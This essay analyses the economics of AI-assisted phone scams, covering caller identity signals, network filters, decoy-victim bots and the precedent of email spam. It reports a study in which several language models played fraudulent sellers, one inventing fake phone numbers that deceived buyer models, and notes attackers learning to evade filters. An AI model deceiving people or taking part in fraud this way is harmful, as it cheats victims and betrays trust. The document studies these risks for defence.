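*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from the freelance work site Freelancer.com to simulate hiring when AI makes written applications useless as evidence of ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

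People may be slow to adjust to AI voice agents. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that readers still form overly positive impressions of people from their written messages, even though AI writing tools are now widespread. If the same is true of phone calls, fraudsters will benefit for some time because people will trust fluent voices more than they should.

Asking for a name doesn't help unless somebody checks it. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten language models play both sides of text chats in which a seller offers free patio furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. When the seller went along with the scam, three kinds of buyer paid in 87 to 92 percent of chats. Guarded buyers, who wanted a phone number, a full name or a profile with some history, paid in only 21 percent.

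Some sellers invented an identity. The model Kimi made up a phone number in 16 chats with guarded buyers, and all 16 buyers paid. The numbers were in a range reserved for fiction, so one phone call would have exposed them, but the simulation did not allow calls. The buyers were also models, so the payment rates are weak evidence about real shoppers. They do show how easily a fluent seller can satisfy a request for identity when the buyer cannot verify the answer.

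A signal need not burden honest callers. Using models of animal communication, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) found in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* that honest signals can leave the sender no worse off, or even better off. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, attribute honesty to what a cheater could lose. A clinic could therefore get a trustworthy signature after one check of its registration papers, provided that a fraudster, or whoever vouches for one, stands to lose much more than the effort of that check.

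Checking whether a caller sounds human fails this test because a fraudster loses nothing by sounding human. Checking which provider vouches for the caller, and what that provider stands to lose, can keep working as voice agents improve, because the provider's penalty does not depend on how fluent the agent is. This check fails when the provider has nothing to lose, as with the renamed companies described earlier, unless the provider has paid a bond in advance.

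The provider's loss must also depend on how carefully it vouches for callers. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) describes the FCC's November ban on several Chinese firms as a measure against both espionage and scam calls, so a careless domestic provider has little reason to think it could lose its own access to numbers.

### Who learns faster

Attackers can study a screening assistant for as long as they like, because phone makers sell the same assistant to everyone. They don't need to know exactly how it works. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek showed that an attacker can learn enough about some common types of filter to write messages that evade them, and demonstrated this on spam data.

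Network defenses are harder for attackers to study because carriers and analytics companies keep their scoring secret and can change it overnight. These companies also see calls from the same source reach thousands of phones, while a gang sees only what happens to its own calls. Each test a gang runs shortens the useful life of the caller identity it uses, and the gang can rarely tell which clue got a call blocked. The defenders' advantage depends on carriers sharing what they see, because a gang banned by one provider can otherwise start again with another.

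Mistakes are much more serious for defenders than for attackers. A failed attempt costs the gang in the example a few cents, but a wrongly blocked call may be from a hospital. Dalvi and colleagues scored a missed spam message as a loss of 1 point and a wrongly blocked legitimate one as a loss of 10, 100 or 1,000. With penalties like these, the best filter lets through a good deal of what it is meant to stop, and gangs make their money from that.

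Gangs can also choose which AI model to use, so one company's refusal protects few people if a gang can rent another model the same day. In Squire's test, Grok refused to play the seller in all 120 chats, and Claude Opus usually changed the terms so that the buyer paid nothing until delivery. The other eight models complied in almost every chat.

### Making the caller waste money

Basta, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Game of Phones* that blocking imposes no direct cost on scammers, who can immediately move on to new targets. That is nearly true for spoofers, but a gang that rents its numbers loses part of what it paid for them when filters block them early.

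Basta and colleagues propose answering scam calls with decoy victims, much as O2 does with Daisy. Decoys could be expensive for a gang that uses voice agents. In the starting example, filters stop half of the calls. If a decoy answered those calls and kept each voice agent talking for 109 seconds, the gang would pay an extra 19 cents per attempt, based on the 38.5 cents that such a call cost in the 2024 experiment. The extra cost would be 6 cents if AI services cost a quarter as much. Both amounts are more than the 5 cents the gang earns per attempt.

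Defense would be expensive too. Basta and colleagues estimate $0.10 to $0.30 per conversation. TransNexus' July 2026 share implies about 1.2 billion scam robocalls that month. Answering half of them at $0.10 each would cost about $700 million a year, compared with $1.1 billion in reported losses to phone fraud. The cost would fall if gangs gave up, but carriers might then drop the decoys, just as inspectors cut back when crime is rare. Filters also stop some honest callers, who would be connected to a decoy.

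Whether the decoys would win is uncertain. Basta and colleagues simulated 300 conversations in which the same model played both the scammer and the decoy. The scammer won 41 percent of the conversations with DeepSeek, 49 percent with GPT-4 and 88 percent with Mixtral. If the scammer hung up early, that counted against the decoy, although it would be a good result for a real phone owner. GPT-4 and Mixtral are also several generations old.

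Satyam and colleagues are more optimistic about decoys. In their model, the scammer can't tell at first whether a "victim" is real and updates its belief after every reply. A scammer who rejects a real victim loses one payment, while one who trusts a decoy may reveal a mule account, a bank account in someone else's name that receives stolen money. Defenders can report that account, forcing the scammer to replace it. In the model, scamming becomes unprofitable once decoys are common enough, and the defender gains more if both sides improve at the same pace.

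That result depends on the starting values the researchers chose, and their model leaves out call filters and treats the defenders' identities as email accounts. It does identify a cost that the profit formula omits, which is that a fraudster needs somewhere to receive the money as well as a way to make calls. A bank can shut down the receiving account no matter how convincing the caller is.

### What happened with email

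Email is the closest precedent, because it also originally let senders write any "from" address. Three defenses together made spam manageable. Sender authentication lets the receiving service check whether a domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, authorized a message. Reputation systems score each domain and mail server by its past behavior. Large mailbox companies filter mail centrally, so what they learn from one user's spam protects the rest.

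Email authentication gave each sender a stable identity to which mailbox companies could attach a reputation. It was not enough on its own, since a spammer can also register a domain and sign messages from it. New domains have no reputation, so mailbox companies treat them cautiously until they have a record. In the profit formula, this raises the cost of an identity for honest newcomers as well as spammers. A US phone number with an A-level signature is roughly comparable to an authenticated but unknown domain.

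Email defenses greatly cut the spam that reaches inboxes, but spammers still send enormous amounts. The amount of spam also became a poor measure of harm, because filters work best against bulk mail and a fraudster who sends a few convincing messages can earn more from each. According to Satyam and colleagues, the FBI's internet crime center recorded $20.9 billion in losses from all kinds of online crime in 2025, 26 percent more than the year before.

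Phone carriers have a harder filtering job than email providers. An email provider can read the whole message and delay it for a minute to check it, while a carrier has to decide before anyone speaks. A wrongly filtered email stays in the spam folder, where the recipient may find it, but a wrongly blocked call is often lost. Phone numbers also pass between customers more easily than company domains do, so a number's reputation is less reliable. Phone defenses could probably achieve results similar to email's, but less completely and with more harm to honest callers.

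### Cycles, defender advantage or unanswered phones

The strongest evidence for continuing cycles is that robocall volume has hardly changed despite the signing rules and several rounds of enforcement. The monthly count in YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) fits that pattern. Gangs blocked on one route have also moved to others, as happened in Britain. But steady totals could also mean that the two sides have reached a stable balance with a lot of fraud, and a monthly call count can't distinguish between these explanations.

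Defenders could gain a lasting advantage if identities became expensive and short-lived. Regulators would mainly need to make checking worthwhile for the few dozen carriers that seem to handle most illegal calls. A fluent AI voice would be little help to a gang that couldn't get its calls onto the network. The main objection is that gangs can also take more from each victim. If an identity cost $100 and lasted 200 calls, it would add $0.50 to the cost of each attempt. With the other terms unchanged, a gang would need to take about $10,600 from each victim to break even. Criminals who choose wealthy victims could manage that, so there might be far fewer calls but much larger losses per victim.

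People might instead stop answering strangers. WJR already advises listeners not to pick up when they don't recognize the caller, and WSOC TV's *Unwanted calls* (2026) describes a couple considering giving up their landline because of spoofed scam calls. In the letter example, cheaper letters directly make the employer more indifferent. If only 6 percent of people answered, the gang in the starting example could not break even at any identity price. That would be a stable balance with little fraud, but clinics and employers could no longer reach people by phone.

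Even if many people stopped answering calls from strangers, the fraud might continue, because those who stopped would probably be the most suspicious. If the half who hang up on strangers today stopped answering, the gang would have half as many conversations but nearly as many victims. Its revenue per attempt would stay close to $0.05, while its cost per attempt would fall by about half. Ignoring strangers' calls could therefore make fraud more profitable and leave the most trusting people as its targets.

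The three outcomes should look different in the data.

| Measure | Cycles continue | Defenders gain | People stop answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a working account or number | Rises and falls | Rises and stays high | Little change |
| Calls made before providers block a number | Rise and fall | Keep falling | Little change |
| Honest strangers' calls that people answer | Little change | More | Fewer |
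| Losses across calls, texts and messaging apps | Swing around the same level | Fall | Fall slowly, or shift to the people who still answer |

For now, attackers and defenders seem most likely to keep cycling rather than reach a stable balance, because no US rule yet makes a careless provider lose more than it earns from bad traffic. Carriers could already report how many calls come from a number before they block it, and how often people answer calls from clinics and schools. Regulators would learn more from those two figures than from another monthly count of robocalls.
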